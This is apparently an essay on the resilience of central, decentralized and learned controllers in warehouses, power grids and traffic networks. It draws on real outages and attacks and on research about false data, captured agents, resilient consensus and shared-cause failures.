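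The decentralized agents also relied on a central controller, which collected their choices and then set the fixed generators and network switches. The controller never failed in the tests. A harder test would cut it off for the first few hours after the storm.

Wang and colleagues also tested a network with 69 connection points and twelve mobile units, but did not report a centrally controlled baseline for it. In both networks, the repair crews restored the most power. In one scenario on the smaller network, the crew's repairs restored 6,363 kilowatt-hours, the generator 3,211 and the battery 692. Under central dispatch, losing contact with the crew would therefore probably do more harm than losing contact with the generator or the battery.

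### Fleets that wait for instructions

A warehouse fleet can depend on a central server for every move. *A Holistic Architecture for Monitoring and Optimization of Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding* (2025) describes a test fleet of seven real robots under conventional control. The server holds all the plans and sends each robot one action at a time. The robot reports when it has finished, and the server checks whether the next action can start. If the server crashed, each robot would finish its current action and wait. Stopping is the safe choice because the robots can't detect or contact one another, so one that carried on could not avoid the others.

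Sun, Xu and Malikopoulos (2026), in *Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Warehouse Robot Coordination under Communication Loss*, divided simulated fleets of 20 to 100 robots into four groups. A learned coordinator in each group commands its robots and exchanges messages with the other three coordinators, with no controller above them. This also reduces network traffic. In a fleet of 100, each robot reports to the other three groups, so the fleet sends at most 300 robot reports per step, compared with 9,900 if every robot reported to every other.

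The messages between groups failed 20, 40 or 60 percent of the time, and each coordinator used a recurrent network to estimate what it had missed. In fleets of 40 and 60 robots, a larger share reached their goals than under IC3Net, an earlier learning method, at every level of loss. Sun and colleagues also compared training scores with those of a design in which each robot chose its own moves and sent messages to all the others. With 60 robots and 20 percent loss, that design scored far lower.

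A safety program checks each group's proposed moves before the robots carry them out. For robots in other groups, it considers every position they could reach in one step. If a proposal could lead to a collision, the program tries up to 500 combinations of commands, changing those of one or two robots at a time. If none works, it makes the whole group wait. A group of 25 robots has 4,901 such combinations, counting the original proposal, so the program may stop the group when a safe move exists. In the safety tests Sun and colleagues report, which used 20 percent message loss, the program changed between 3 and 8 percent of commands and no robots collided. The tests did not cover higher losses, where the program would depend more on estimated positions, which could be wrong.

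These simulations show that regional coordinators can cope with lost messages, but no coordinator failed in any of them, and links inside a group were perfect. Losing one coordinator in a fleet of 100 would leave 25 robots without commands. Since Sun and colleagues assign robots to groups regardless of location, the stopped robots could be scattered across the floor, blocking aisles that the other 75 need. Groups based on location would confine the blockage to one part of the warehouse.

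Other researchers train agents to handle failed teammates. *Towards Fault Tolerance in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes learned teams as highly vulnerable to unexpected faults, and adds a mechanism that detects faulty agents and adjusts how much weight the others give them. In *Learning Robust Multi-Agent Policies via Selective Adversarial Fault Induction*, Mguni, Sun and colleagues (2025) use one learned program to choose which agent fails during training and when, and another to control how the failed agent behaves. The gains reached 116.7 percent in a combat game and 44.6 percent in a food-gathering game. Choosing the worst moment for a failure would be useful in training robot fleets, because a robot that fails at a crossing does more harm than one that fails in a parking bay. However, these results come from games, and a failed teammate is a much smaller loss than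 a failed planner.

### A cloud outage that stopped warehouses

On October 20, 2025, a real outage of a central service affected Amazon's own logistics. Amazon reported rising errors at its cloud site in Northern Virginia from about 3 a.m. Eastern time, according to NPR's *Outage at Amazon Web Services disrupts websites across the internet* (2025). Built In's *AWS Went Down — and Took the Internet With It* explains that programs could no longer reliably look up the network addresses of the services they needed.

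Amazon's package systems run on the same cloud, GeekWire reported, and workers described downtime at its warehouses. One wrote on Reddit that they had spent 10 hours ready to restart at any moment. AfroTech reported that warehouse and delivery staff told CNBC they had lost access to internal tools. Some customers learned that their packages would arrive a day late.

Reuters' *Amazon says AWS cloud service is back to normal after outage* (2025) reports Amazon's statement that its cloud had returned to normal by Monday afternoon, with a backlog of messages that would take a few more hours to process. Packages that had never left a warehouse still had to be shipped after that. A test that stops measuring losses when the central computer restarts would miss these delays.

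None of these accounts attributes the stoppage to a learned controller. Workers lost ordinary software tools, and the accounts don't show whether Amazon's learned robot coordination also failed. The case is still relevant to learned control because a cloud outage stops a learned fleet manager that runs in the cloud, however well it was trained.

Cloud customers can spread their work across several regions, but much of it sits in Northern Virginia, an internet analyst told Fortune (2025). An earlier outage, in December 2021, had also disrupted Amazon's logistics. Soper (2021), in *Amazon packages pile up as AWS outage spawns delivery havoc*, reported that it kept drivers from getting routes or packages and cut off the app Amazon used to communicate with them.

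Logistics companies that keep separate systems may lose less when a shared service fails. A Microsoft outage that began on November 12, 2026 took down email and office services worldwide. Robinson (2026, *Microsoft outage hits global food and drink*) quotes a source at a large British fresh-food supplier who expected orders to go through anyway, because many food companies handle them on their own systems. The supermarket chain Asda lost some online functions, such as password resets, but its stores ran as normal. The head of the trade body Logistics UK said that many companies train for such events and keep manual processes in reserve. These accounts date from during the outage, when nobody had yet measured how many deliveries were late.

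## Testing with a compromised controller

A backup plan triggered by a controller's silence can start after a crash, but not after a compromise, because a compromised controller keeps sending commands and messages in the correct format. Researchers have simulated both controllers that follow an attacker's orders and controllers fed false data. Most of these studies use learned controllers and don't compare architectures. The study closest to a direct comparison uses conventional control in a simulated chemical process.

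### How far one capture reaches

In the town with twenty junctions, an attacker who captures one cabinet can hold one main road on red, while an attacker who captures a central controller can hold main roads on red throughout the town at once. A captured controller can also mislead whoever relies on its reports, and the architecture determines who that is.

| Captured controller | What it commands | Who receives its false reports | Who could notice |
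|---|---|---|---|
| Central controller | All equipment | Operators who watch the system through it | Drivers, field crews, separate meters |
| Local controller without messages | Its own site | Nobody, unless it reports to a monitor | People on site, or a monitor with other readings |
| Local controller with messages | Its own site | Its neighbours, and others through them | Neighbours that compare its reports with their own readings |
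| Coordinator above local controllers | Goals and settings, but no equipment directly | Every local controller | Local controllers that check its instructions against fixed limits |

Parker, Wu and Christofides report in *Cybersecurity in Process Control, Operations, and Supply Chain* that attackers used the operators' own control system to cut power to more than 200,000 people in Ukraine in 2015. That system was conventional, but an attacker who directs a learned central controller would have the same reach.

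Fixed limits at each site reduce the harm a compromised central controller can do. If a signal cabinet blocks any red light longer than two minutes, the central controller can still make traffic worse but cannot close a road. The San Anselmo controller's list of permitted signal plans would help in the same way, provided that something outside the compromised program enforces it.

The central controller is a more valuable target than any one signal cabinet, but it is a single site that staff can guard, while the cabinets stand on street corners. Calculations that assume independent crashes don't apply to attacks, because attackers choose the weakest cabinet and the most damaging time, and one shared vulnerability may give them access to every cabinet.

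A compromised local controller may be easier to notice than a compromised centre. If junction 7 reports free-flowing traffic while cars back up from it into junction 6, anyone with both readings can tell that something is wrong. A compromised centre causes more visible trouble, but the operators' screens may depend on the compromised computer. Parker and colleagues describe false data that repeats genuine earlier readings, which ordinary alarms accept because every value was once normal. Operators can check their screens against a few meters that report to them over a separate line.

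*Centralized Versus Decentralized Detection of Attacks in Stochastic Interconnected Systems* (Anguluri, Katewa and Pasqualetti, 2019) compares a detector that has a model of the whole system with detectors that each have a model of one part. Either kind can outperform the other, depending on the system and the attack.

In a simplified example, a grid has 100 meters, each with a typical error of 1 unit, and a central detector adds up the squared errors. With honest data the total averages 100 and typically varies by about 14. An attacker who shifts one meter by 4 units adds about 16 to the total, which is hard to distinguish from normal variation. A local detector on that meter would raise an alarm because the shift is four times the meter's usual error. If the attacker instead shifts all 100 meters by 0.8 units, no local detector raises an alarm, but the central total rises by 64, more than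 four times its usual variation. The central detector could also test each meter separately, but with 100 tests it would need a stricter threshold to avoid frequent false alarms.

### One captured agent in a team

A captured agent can do more harm than its share of the equipment suggests, partly because its partners have learned to rely on it. In the tunnel with two pumps and fixed roles, an attacker who captures agent 1 and stops its repairs floods the tunnel, because agent 2 has learned to leave repairs to agent 1.

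The captured agent can also push its partners into situations that never came up in training. Agents that train together mostly experience the conditions their own good behaviour produces. If a captured junction releases sixty cars at once into streets where its neighbours have only ever received twenty, their training has not prepared them for that load, and their reactions may spread the congestion.

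Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues (2020) described *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* as the first study of learned teams under attack. They tested a team of five agents in StarCraft II, a battle game used as a research benchmark. The agents trained with shared information, then each acted on its own observations. Falsifying one agent's observations cut the team's average reward from 20 to 9.4 and its win rate from 98.9 percent to zero.

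On average, the false data changed the agent's 96 inputs, each between −1 and 1, by a total of 8.3. It lowered the reward by 10.62 points, almost as much as the 10.65 lost when the attacker controlled the agent directly. Securing a controller's software therefore helps little if an attacker can still alter its readings.

A single agent acting at random left the team with a 3.4 percent win rate, so much of the damage required no strategy. In another test, the captured agent always took the action that its own estimates ranked lowest. It walked out of sight and hid, which was much like removing it from the team, and the team won 1 percent of its games. The opposing team had the same five units, so losing one was enough to lose nearly every battle. Lin and colleagues' result is thus weaker evidence of misplaced trust between agents than it first appears. It probably also overstates what one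 captured junction would do to a town, where service can get worse without failing completely.

*Towards Comprehensive Testing on the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, the 2022 follow-up in the same game, found that two standard training methods, QMIX and MAPPO, both failed when one agent turned against the team. That agent first fled and then began to influence the others. Teams trained with QMIX still won sometimes in a scenario with eleven agents, where one agent is a smaller part of the team. When the attack falsified observations instead, the agents behaved fairly normally but stopped cooperating, which a monitor that checks each agent separately could miss.

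An attacker can also interfere with the messages agents receive. In *Finding the Weakest Link*, Standen, Kim and Szabo (2026) worsened the performance of learned teams in simulated navigation, pursuit and traffic tasks by altering only messages that reached a single agent.

### False data in a small power grid

In *Adversarial Robustness of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Secondary Control*, Shereen, Kazari and Dán tested controllers on a model closer to real infrastructure. They modelled a microgrid, a small grid that can run on its own, with four generators. Each generator had a controller that helped hold the voltage steady. The conventional controllers exchanged readings with their neighbours, while the learned ones set the voltage from their own readings.

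The attacker could falsify every generator's voltage reading by up to 10 percent of the normal voltage. Shereen and colleagues trained a separate program to find the most damaging false readings against each type of controller, then tested each attack on every type. The table shows how far the voltage strayed from normal.

| Voltage controller | Attack developed against it | Strongest of the attacks tried |
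|---|---|---|
| Conventional, using neighbours' readings | 16.6% | 16.9% |
| Conventional, using only its own readings | 13.3% | 13.3% |
| Learned with the A2C algorithm, own readings | 6.8% | 8.9% |
| Learned with the PPO algorithm, own readings | 4.8% | 6.6% |

Dropping the neighbours' readings reduced the harm to the conventional controllers by about a fifth. The learned controllers did better still, which Shereen and colleagues attribute to their more random outputs, which make it harder for an attacker to learn what works. But attacks developed against the conventional controllers hurt the learned ones more than attacks developed against the learned ones themselves. The search for attacks on the learned controllers had evidently missed the worst case, so little harm in such a test may reflect a weak attacker. Testers should also try attacks developed against other controllers.

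Shereen and colleagues found that falsifying the readings of two generators did almost as much harm as falsifying all four. Random false readings did much less harm than learned ones, so a test with random errors would have made every controller look safer. They described the usual centralized alternative, one controller for the whole microgrid, but did not test it.

### Training a central controller against false data

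*Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* (Chung and Zhang, 2026) tested a learned central controller on a model network with 123 connection points and 20 solar installations. Every hour, the controller set the solar inverters, batteries, voltage regulators and capacitor banks. Over 50 simulated days with true data, voltages went outside the permitted band of 5 percent either side of normal 650 times. With false voltage readings, each wrong by no more than 10 percent of normal, violations rose to 5,437.

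They then trained new controllers with false readings mixed in, using either a weaker or a stronger kind of attack.

| Controller | Violations under the weaker attack | Violations under the stronger attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3,000 | 5,437 |
| Trained against the weaker attack | 0 | 257 |
| Trained against the stronger attack | 0 | 0 |

Protection against the stronger attack carried over to the weaker one, but the reverse was only partly true. Both attacks falsified voltage readings within the same limit, so the experiment does not show how these controllers would cope with false battery readings or altered commands. The earlier finding that robustness to one kind of fault carries over poorly to another is a reason to doubt that the protection would extend to these other attacks.

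The specially trained controllers never broke the voltage limits under the attacks they had trained against, but the ordinary controller broke them 650 times even with perfect data, which suggests it had learned its job badly. Chung and Zhang found that it learned more slowly and suggest that false readings gave the others a wider range of conditions to practise on. Part of the specially trained controllers' advantage may therefore come from better training in general rather than from resistance to attacks.

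This defence also covers only false data. An attacker who takes over the central controller can ignore its policy and send any command. Lin and colleagues propose that teams train as if any member could be an adversary, so that the others learn to react. A central controller has no partners to react if it is compromised, so the fixed limits at each site have to restrict what it can do.

### Agreeing on a number when one controller lies

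Some tasks require controllers to agree on one number. Suppose the controllers of five 100-megawatt generators exchange messages to agree on the share of capacity at which all five will run. Four uncompromised controllers propose 0.48, 0.50, 0.52 and 0.54. The fifth, which an attacker has taken over, always reports 0.90.

If every honest controller takes the plain average of the five values, each moves to 2.94/5 = 0.588 after one round. The captured controller's value stays at 0.90, so the honest controllers reach 0.65 in the next round and 0.86 in the tenth, and they end up at 0.90. Together they then produce 360 megawatts instead of about 204. The surplus of 156 megawatts is more than the captured generator's entire capacity, so the attacker gains more by sending a false value than by controlling the generator, although governors would resist part of the surplus.

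LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, designed a rule that removes most of this influence. It works for any chosen number $f$ of captured neighbours. In each round, every honest controller does the following:

1. It collects its neighbours' values and compares them with its own.
2. It drops the $f$ highest values above its own, or all of them if there are fewer than $f$.
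3. It drops the $f$ lowest values below its own in the same way.
4. It averages the remaining values together with its own.

With $f=1$, the first round in the example goes like this.

| Own value | Drops | Averages | New value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.48 | 0.90 | 0.48, 0.50, 0.52, 0.54 | 0.51 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 and 0.90 | 0.50, 0.52, 0.54 | 0.52 |
| 0.52 | 0.48 and 0.90 | 0.50, 0.52, 0.54 | 0.52 |
| 0.54 | 0.48 and 0.90 | 0.50, 0.52, 0.54 | 0.52 |

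The controllers settle at 0.52, and the honest generators produce 208 megawatts, only 4 more than they should. This doesn't require identifying the compromised controller. A false value between 0.48 and 0.54 might pass the filter, but it can't move an honest controller outside the range of the honest starting values.

The rule needs a well-connected network, and *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion* (2012) uses stalemates like the following to show why a large number of links isn't enough. Suppose eight controllers form two groups of four, and each is linked to every other controller in its own group and to one in the other group. One group starts at 0.4 and the other at 0.6. With $f=1$, each controller receives only one value that differs from its own, discards it and keeps its own value. The groups therefore never agree, even though none of the controllers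 sends false values.

The property that matters is called $r$-robustness. In any two separate groups of nodes, at least one group must contain a node with $r$ or more neighbours outside its own group. According to *r-Robustness and (r,s)-Robustness of Circulant Graphs* (2017), a network that is $(2f+1)$-robust is sufficient in two cases:

- no node has more than $f$ captured neighbours, and each captured node sends the same value to everyone;
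- the whole network has at most $f$ captured nodes, which may tell different neighbours different things.

Five fully linked controllers are 3-robust because, of any two separate groups, the smaller has at most two members, and each of them has at least three neighbours outside the group. This is enough to tolerate one compromised controller.

If at most $f$ nodes in total are captured and each sends everyone the same value, the exact requirement is $(f+1,f+1)$-robustness. This means that for any two groups with no nodes in common, either every member of one group has at least $f+1$ neighbours outside it, or at least $f+1$ nodes across the two groups have that many neighbours outside their own group.

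Infrastructure networks often don't meet this condition. In a four-by-four grid of junctions where each exchanges messages only with adjacent junctions, a junction on the line between the left and right halves has just one neighbour on the other side. If the two halves start from different values, they reach the same stalemate as the eight controllers. To avoid this, the town would need extra data links between junctions that don't share a street. Shereen and colleagues' microgrid also lacked the necessary links, so the filtered conventional controller in their test ended up using only its own readings. *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience of Networked Control Systems* (2022) describes the demanding network condition as the tradeoff for a rule that needs little computation.

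### The 3f + 1 rule

Controllers sometimes have to agree exactly, for example on whether to disconnect a district. In 1980, Pease, Shostak and Lamport proved that if $f$ participants may send arbitrary false messages and messages are unsigned, agreement requires at least $3f+1$ participants.

Three controllers are too few to reach reliable agreement when one of them may be sending false messages. Suppose controller A tells B and C to disconnect the district, and C, which an attacker has captured, tells B that A said the opposite. B would receive the same conflicting accounts if A were the captured one and had given B and C different orders, so B can't tell which of them is compromised. If a fourth controller, D, also tells B what it heard from A, B can follow the majority of the three accounts.

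Three controllers are enough if messages are signed so that C can't alter A's order without B noticing. But a signature only proves who sent a message, so a captured controller can still sign its own false readings.

Either architecture needs at least 3f + 1 controllers to tolerate f compromised ones. Twenty junctions that can all contact one another could tolerate up to six, since 3 × 6 + 1 = 19. A centralized town could run four copies of the central computer and tolerate the compromise of one, but copies of the same software may share the flaw that let the attacker in. A single spare is useful against a crash but not against a compromise, because when two computers disagree, nobody can tell which one is right.

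### What agreement leaves unprotected

Resilient averaging protects the value the controllers agree on, but it doesn't stop the compromised controller from shutting down its own generator or check how a learned policy uses that value.

Filtering also suits only reports that should be similar. Neighbouring queues can differ for good reasons, and a junction that filtered the reports would discard the only one showing a real jam. In the generator example, the value of 0.90 might come from an honest controller that has the only working meter on an overloaded line. Messages between learned agents are even harder to filter, because they may be numbers whose meaning the agents worked out during training, with no natural order from low to high.

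Some newer designs reduce a suspicious neighbour's influence instead of ignoring its reports entirely. *Resilient Hierarchical Power Control for Hybrid GFL/GFM Microgrids Under Mixed Cyber-Attacks* (Ding, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a layered design in which a coordinator sets an economic schedule and local controllers agree on how to share unexpected demand. Each local controller gives less weight to neighbours whose reports differ from its own at that moment, on recent average or over a longer history. The longer comparisons are meant to catch false reports that are only slightly wrong at any one moment. In simulations on a network with 33 connection points, the design shared power more accurately than conventional methods.

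The modelled attacks alter messages between local controllers. Some of those controllers also follow a target from the coordinator. The design doesn't weight that target the way it weights neighbours' messages, so its protection against a compromised neighbour doesn't extend to a compromised coordinator.

### A direct comparison in a chemical process

Chen, Wu and Christofides (2021), whose study Parker and colleagues summarize, compared all three architectures under attack. They simulated two chemical reactors in series, both converting one substance into another. The controllers used model predictive control, a conventional method that simulates the next several steps, applies the first step of the best plan and then recalculates.

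The centralized version solved one planning problem for both reactors. The decentralized version had a separate controller for each reactor, with no exchange between them. The distributed version also had two controllers, but they exchanged their planned actions. Chen, Wu and Christofides then applied several standard kinds of false data. Decentralized control was the most robust but performed slightly worse than the other two.

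Parker and colleagues give the ranking but not the size of either difference. In their general description of the decentralized design, each controller may still receive readings from the whole plant, so it differs from the distributed design mainly in not exchanging plans. The test falsified data rather than capturing a controller, and two reactors are very different from twenty junctions. Within those limits, it supports the expectation that sending fewer messages gives an attacker fewer ways to get in.

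The study paired the controllers with neural networks that detected attacks. In runs with decentralized control, the detector identified a sudden large error in one temperature sensor after about 1.2 minutes, and an error that started small and grew after 3 minutes. The controllers then switched to secure back-up sensors, and the reactors stayed in or returned to their safe operating range. This recovery depended on spare sensors that the attacker couldn't reach, which a centralized design could also have.

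Detectors that raise alarms faster also raise more false ones. A detector that runs every minute and is wrong 1 percent of the time raises about 14 false alarms a day. Parker and colleagues describe detectors that wait for several suspicious results within a short window before confirming an attack. Requiring three in a row would cut false alarms to about one every two years if the errors were independent, which they seldom are, but it would also delay confirmation of a real attack by at least two minutes.

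The same group also designed a layered control system for a plant with two reactors and a separator. Simple lower controllers with dedicated temperature sensors keep the process stable, while an upper controller uses networked sensors to improve performance. When an attack detector raises an alarm, the plant can shut off the upper controller and run on the lower ones. The detectors classified between 91 and 100 percent of test cases correctly, depending on the noise and the number of attack types. This design should also help if an attacker captures the upper controller, provided that the lower ones can reject its commands and the shut-off doesn't run through it.

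For distributed control, Parker and colleagues suggest stopping the messages between controllers once an alarm sounds, so that decentralization reduces the plant's performance only during an attack. A narrower response is to remove only the compromised agent. In simulations in Frost and Nieße's *Architectures for Robust Self-Organizing Energy Systems under Information and Control Constraints* (2026), this restored normal results whether a central program or the agent's neighbours removed it, though the neighbours needed more messages.

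## Checking for faults that many controllers share

Removing one compromised controller helps only if the others are sound, and they may all have the same flaw. Twenty signal cabinets may come from one vendor, open with one password, depend on one cloud account and install the same software update on the same night. Learned controllers may also share a trained policy. Even devices from different makers can be preset to switch off at the same reading.

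### What a small shared cause does to the odds

Suppose that each of 30 sites has a 5 percent chance of being out of service on any given day. If the sites fail independently, the chance of losing all of them on the same day is 0.05<sup>30</sup>, or about 10<sup>−39</sup>, which is zero for any practical purpose. Now suppose that a tenth of each site's risk comes from a cause that disables every site, such as a bad update. Reliability engineers write the shared fraction as $\beta$, and the chance of losing all $n$ sites becomes roughly

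$$P(\text{all out})\approx \beta p+\big((1-\beta)\,p\big)^n$$

With $p=0.05$, $\beta=0.1$ and $n=30$, the second term is still negligible, but the first raises the probability of a total outage to 0.5 percent, or nearly two days a year.

Adding 30 more sites does not change the 0.5 percent, and neither does making each site more reliable against its own faults. Even if only a thousandth of the risk were shared, the chance of a total outage would be one in 20,000.

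With or without a shared cause, each site is out about 5 percent of the time, and an average of 1.5 sites are out on any day. A shared cause changes only how often sites fail on the same day. A log may not show this, because a shared fault with a one-in-5,000 chance per day would take about 14 years to appear, on average. It is safer to list what the sites have in common and test each item.

| Shared part | How one cause reaches many sites | Check before approval |
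|---|---|---|
| Vendor | One product line has a flaw, or an attacker gets into the maker's remote access | Add up the equipment that each maker can reach |
| Password | One stolen login opens every cabinet | Try each site's login at the other sites |
| Cloud account | The account lapses or the cloud service fails | Cut the connection and record what each site does |
| Software update | A bad update arrives everywhere overnight | Install it at a few sites first and wait |
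| Trained policy | An unfamiliar input leads every copy to the same mistake | Give all copies the same inputs and add up their actions |
| Preset threshold | Every device switches at the same reading | Add up the equipment behind each threshold |

Rooftop solar power looks dispersed but has shared parts. Each inverter runs by itself, but its maker can often reach it over the internet. An industry expert told PV Tech that these "small systems are controlled from a central point". pv Europe reports that in 2023 seven brands could each remotely control more than 10 gigawatts (GW) of installed capacity, while the continental European grid keeps reserves for a sudden loss of 3 GW. Installed capacity overstates the danger, since panels rarely reach full output and produce nothing at night, but at noon on a sunny day one maker could still control several times the reserve.

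### Thirty energy sites in Poland

CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report*, published by the national response team in January 2026, describes an attack on at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland on 29 December 2025. The farms kept generating, but they lost contact with the companies that run the local grids, which could no longer control them remotely. The national grid stayed stable, and analyses indicated that it would have done so even if all 30 farms had stopped.

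The farms stood at separate sites with their own equipment, but default passwords were widespread. CERT Polska also says that reusing accounts and passwords across facilities is common in the industry. Some farms had changed the password on the computer that shows local staff the state of the equipment. The attacker tried and failed to get into those computers, and did not damage them.

The power kept flowing partly because the turbines and panels did not need instructions from the grid companies. Warehouse robots that wait for a server's next order would have stopped. Local control is not the full explanation, though, because CERT Polska judged that the attacker had enough access to threaten generation too.

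The sites were hit together even though they were dispersed. No learned controller was involved, but learned controllers behind the same passwords would have been just as exposed.

CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, published in August 2026, reports that the attack also reached a plant that supplies heat to about 50,000 people. The attacker got in from a wind farm, through a private mobile network that a grid company managed for many sites. A steam turbine and a water treatment system stopped. Staff soon restarted them, and no customer lost heat or electricity. The list of shared parts should therefore include the communication network, even when the sites that use it have different owners and equipment.

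The plant's staff first blamed a maintenance contractor and reported the stoppage only for information. CERT Polska knew about the other attacks that day, so it investigated the stoppage as a possible attack. One site's records were not enough to tell an accident from sabotage, but reports from many sites were. This is an argument for central monitoring, which a town or a grid can have without central control.

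### The same threshold in every inverter

Devices can also cause trouble together when none has been attacked and each works as intended. Germany discovered such a problem in its solar inverters. Europe's grid runs at 50 hertz, and the frequency rises when supply exceeds demand. Until 2011, German rules required generators on the low-voltage network, including rooftop solar systems, to disconnect at 50.2 hertz.

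The rule made sense for a single rooftop system. *Dispersed Generation Impact on CE Region Security* (2014), by ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators, explains that an unusual frequency may mean part of the network has split off from the main grid, and generators that keep that part live can endanger people. Disconnecting also helps the grid when it has too much power, as long as few generators do it.

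After solar power grew, about 9 GW of it could have shut down abruptly at 50.2 hertz, according to *Grid-related ancillary services* from Germany's economics ministry (BMWi). The European reserve was up to 3 GW. A grid with 2 GW too much power would be 7 GW short if 9 GW disconnected.

ENTSO-E simulated what could follow, assuming that Germany and Italy had finished the upgrades they were then making to their generators:

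1. Demand is low, at 220 GW, and the frequency is already 50.1 hertz when 2 GW of demand disappears.
2. The frequency passes 50.2 hertz, and 6.3 GW of small generators disconnect.
3. The grid is now short of power, so the frequency falls. Another 0.7 GW disconnects between 49.8 and 49.6 hertz, because many small generators also have a lower limit.
4. At 49.5 hertz, more than 5 GW more disconnects.
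5. The frequency keeps falling until automatic load shedding begins.

A surplus of 2 GW thus leads to a shortage that cuts off customers. When ENTSO-E limited the loss at 50.2 hertz to 4.5 GW, the simulated frequency stopped falling just above 49.7 hertz and no customers lost power.

This risk was found by calculation. VDE's *Nachrüstung von Solarstromanlagen zur Lösung der 50,2-Hz-Problematik geplant* (2011), a press release from the German electrical engineering association, says that the frequency had never reached 50.2 hertz in normal operation. It recommends changing the settings of about 315,000 solar systems, at an estimated cost of 65 to 175 million euros, so that they lower their output gradually between 50.2 and 51.5 hertz. Some older inverters could only switch off completely, so the plan gave them different cut-off points to make the group's output fall gradually. If 9 GW were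 spread evenly over that range, a rise from 50.2 to 50.3 hertz would remove about 0.7 GW instead of all 9.

A central controller would have had little chance of stopping the cascade. In the simulation, the frequency falls to the lower thresholds within seconds, and grid operators had no practical way to command hundreds of thousands of small generators individually. The useful system-wide check was to add up, in advance, how much capacity would switch off at each frequency. *The German 50.2 Hz problem*, published by DNV, a company that tests energy equipment, recommends testing the whole system as well as its components. A test of a single inverter would have found nothing wrong, because the rule required it to disconnect at 50.2 hertz.

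The sum of capacity that would disconnect has to cover every frequency threshold. BMWi describes a second problem at 49.5 hertz, where wind, biomass and other plants with a total capacity of 27 GW would disconnect. Correcting it required changing the settings at about 21,000 more plants.

### Ninety seconds in Spain and Portugal

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. Restoring it took up to 16 hours in Spain and 12 in Portugal. ENTSO-E (2026) attributes the blackout to many interacting factors. The most important was voltage, which depends partly on reactive power, which flows back and forth in an alternating-current grid without delivering energy. Equipment that absorbs reactive power holds the voltage down.

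Most Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output. When their output fell, they absorbed less, and the voltage rose. The table follows the sequence in Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* and ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026).

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:03 to 12:22 | Power swings back and forth across the grid in two episodes. Operators cut exports and reconnect lines, which calms the swings but raises the voltage. |
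| From 12:32:00 | Large renewable plants lower their output by about 500 MW. Small wind and solar units lower theirs by another 208 MW or disconnect. The voltage rises. |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects because of high voltage, and 355 MW of generation goes with it. |
| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz disconnect, removing 727 MW. |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Plants in several provinces disconnect, removing 928 MW. |
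| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe. |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect. |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France goes, and the grid collapses. |

A plant that disconnects at high voltage protects its own equipment, but it also stops absorbing reactive power, which raises the voltage for the plants that remain. Each disconnection in Spain therefore pushed the voltage further up, whereas the inverters' response in Germany moved the frequency in the right direction but was too large.

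In a simplified model, such a chain stops if each disconnection triggers fewer than one other on average. Suppose 20 plants have cut-off points spread evenly between 435 and 445 kilovolts, or two plants per kilovolt. If each disconnection raises the voltage by 0.3 kilovolts, it triggers 0.6 others on average. Those trigger 0.36 more, and so on, for an average total of 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5 plants lost, including the first. If each disconnection raises the voltage by 0.6 kilovolts, it triggers 1.2 others, and the chain runs until no plants are left. A tester can therefore multiply the plants per kilovolt by the kilovolts per disconnection and check that the result is well below 1.

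Spain's rules left little margin for voltage to rise before plants could disconnect. The main grid could run at up to 435 kilovolts, while some plants had to stay connected only up to 435 and others up to 440. The expert panel also found that some plants responded incorrectly even when judged individually. They disconnected below the required voltage, and some did so without the delay that would have let a brief spike pass.

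Automatic load shedding worked as designed but did not help, because its designers had mainly planned for power shortages and falling frequency. Cutting off customers also reduces the load on the lines, which tends to raise the voltage further.

A view of the whole grid would have been most useful before the transformer disconnected at 12:32:57. Spain had reactors, devices that absorb reactive power, but only about 58 percent of their capacity was connected at 12:32. Operators switched them by hand and ran out of time to connect the rest. The panel's simulations show that a larger margin of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. A central program that read voltages across the country might have connected the remaining reactors in the 57 seconds before the disconnection. The panel recommends switching reactors automatically.

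Frequent disconnections due to high voltage were also an earlier sign. EPRI, a power industry research institute, describes them as symptoms of a problem with the whole system, but each plant's records would show only its own disconnections.

A wider view could have changed much less after 12:32:57. Voltage passed 440 kilovolts within about 20 seconds, which the panel's co-leader Klaus Kaschnitz called "more or less the point of no return", according to Eurasia Review's *Iberian Blackout Was ‘First Of Its Kind’, EU Expert Panel Concludes*. Grid operators also had no live data from most rooftop solar systems, many of which disconnected as the voltage rose. A year later, the panel still could not find the cause of some disconnections because data was missing, pv magazine reports.

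According to the extract of the panel's report in *Informe final sobre el apagón del 28-04-2025* (2026), the European scale for grid incidents counts a high-voltage violation only after 30 seconds. Spain's voltage was above 110 percent of normal for only 16 seconds, so an alarm set by this usual definition would not have gone off.

The panel's other main remedy is for plants to adjust their reactive power to the voltage at their own connection, which would counter a voltage rise without waiting for a message. The accounts of the blackout describe conventional equipment, not learned controllers, but the question for both is whether the combined response of all the devices shrinks or enlarges a disturbance.

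### Copies of one policy

Engineers could find the German threshold because it was written in a rule, and they could add up the capacity subject to it. A learned policy can switch abruptly between two actions at a threshold that nobody wrote down, and every copy of the policy switches at the same reading.

Suppose a utility puts the same battery policy into 10,000 homes, and each battery can draw 5 kilowatts. In training, the policy learned to start charging when the price falls below a certain level. When that happens, all 10,000 batteries start at once and demand jumps by 50 megawatts, even though each battery is correctly buying cheap power. A tester can find the jump by giving every copy the same slowly falling price and plotting total demand. The tester also needs to repeat this for other inputs, such as voltage and time of day, and for combinations of them, because a neural network's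 switching point for one input may depend on the others.

Copies of one policy can also make the same mistake when conditions change. If heavy snow hides lane markings from the cameras at twenty junctions, twenty copies will probably misjudge the queues in similar ways. Different policies might make different mistakes, so that some junctions still work well.

Most research on identical and varied policies measures performance. In tests by Li and colleagues, sharing one policy made results worse on average, and Hu and colleagues' shared policy performed worst with missing lanes.

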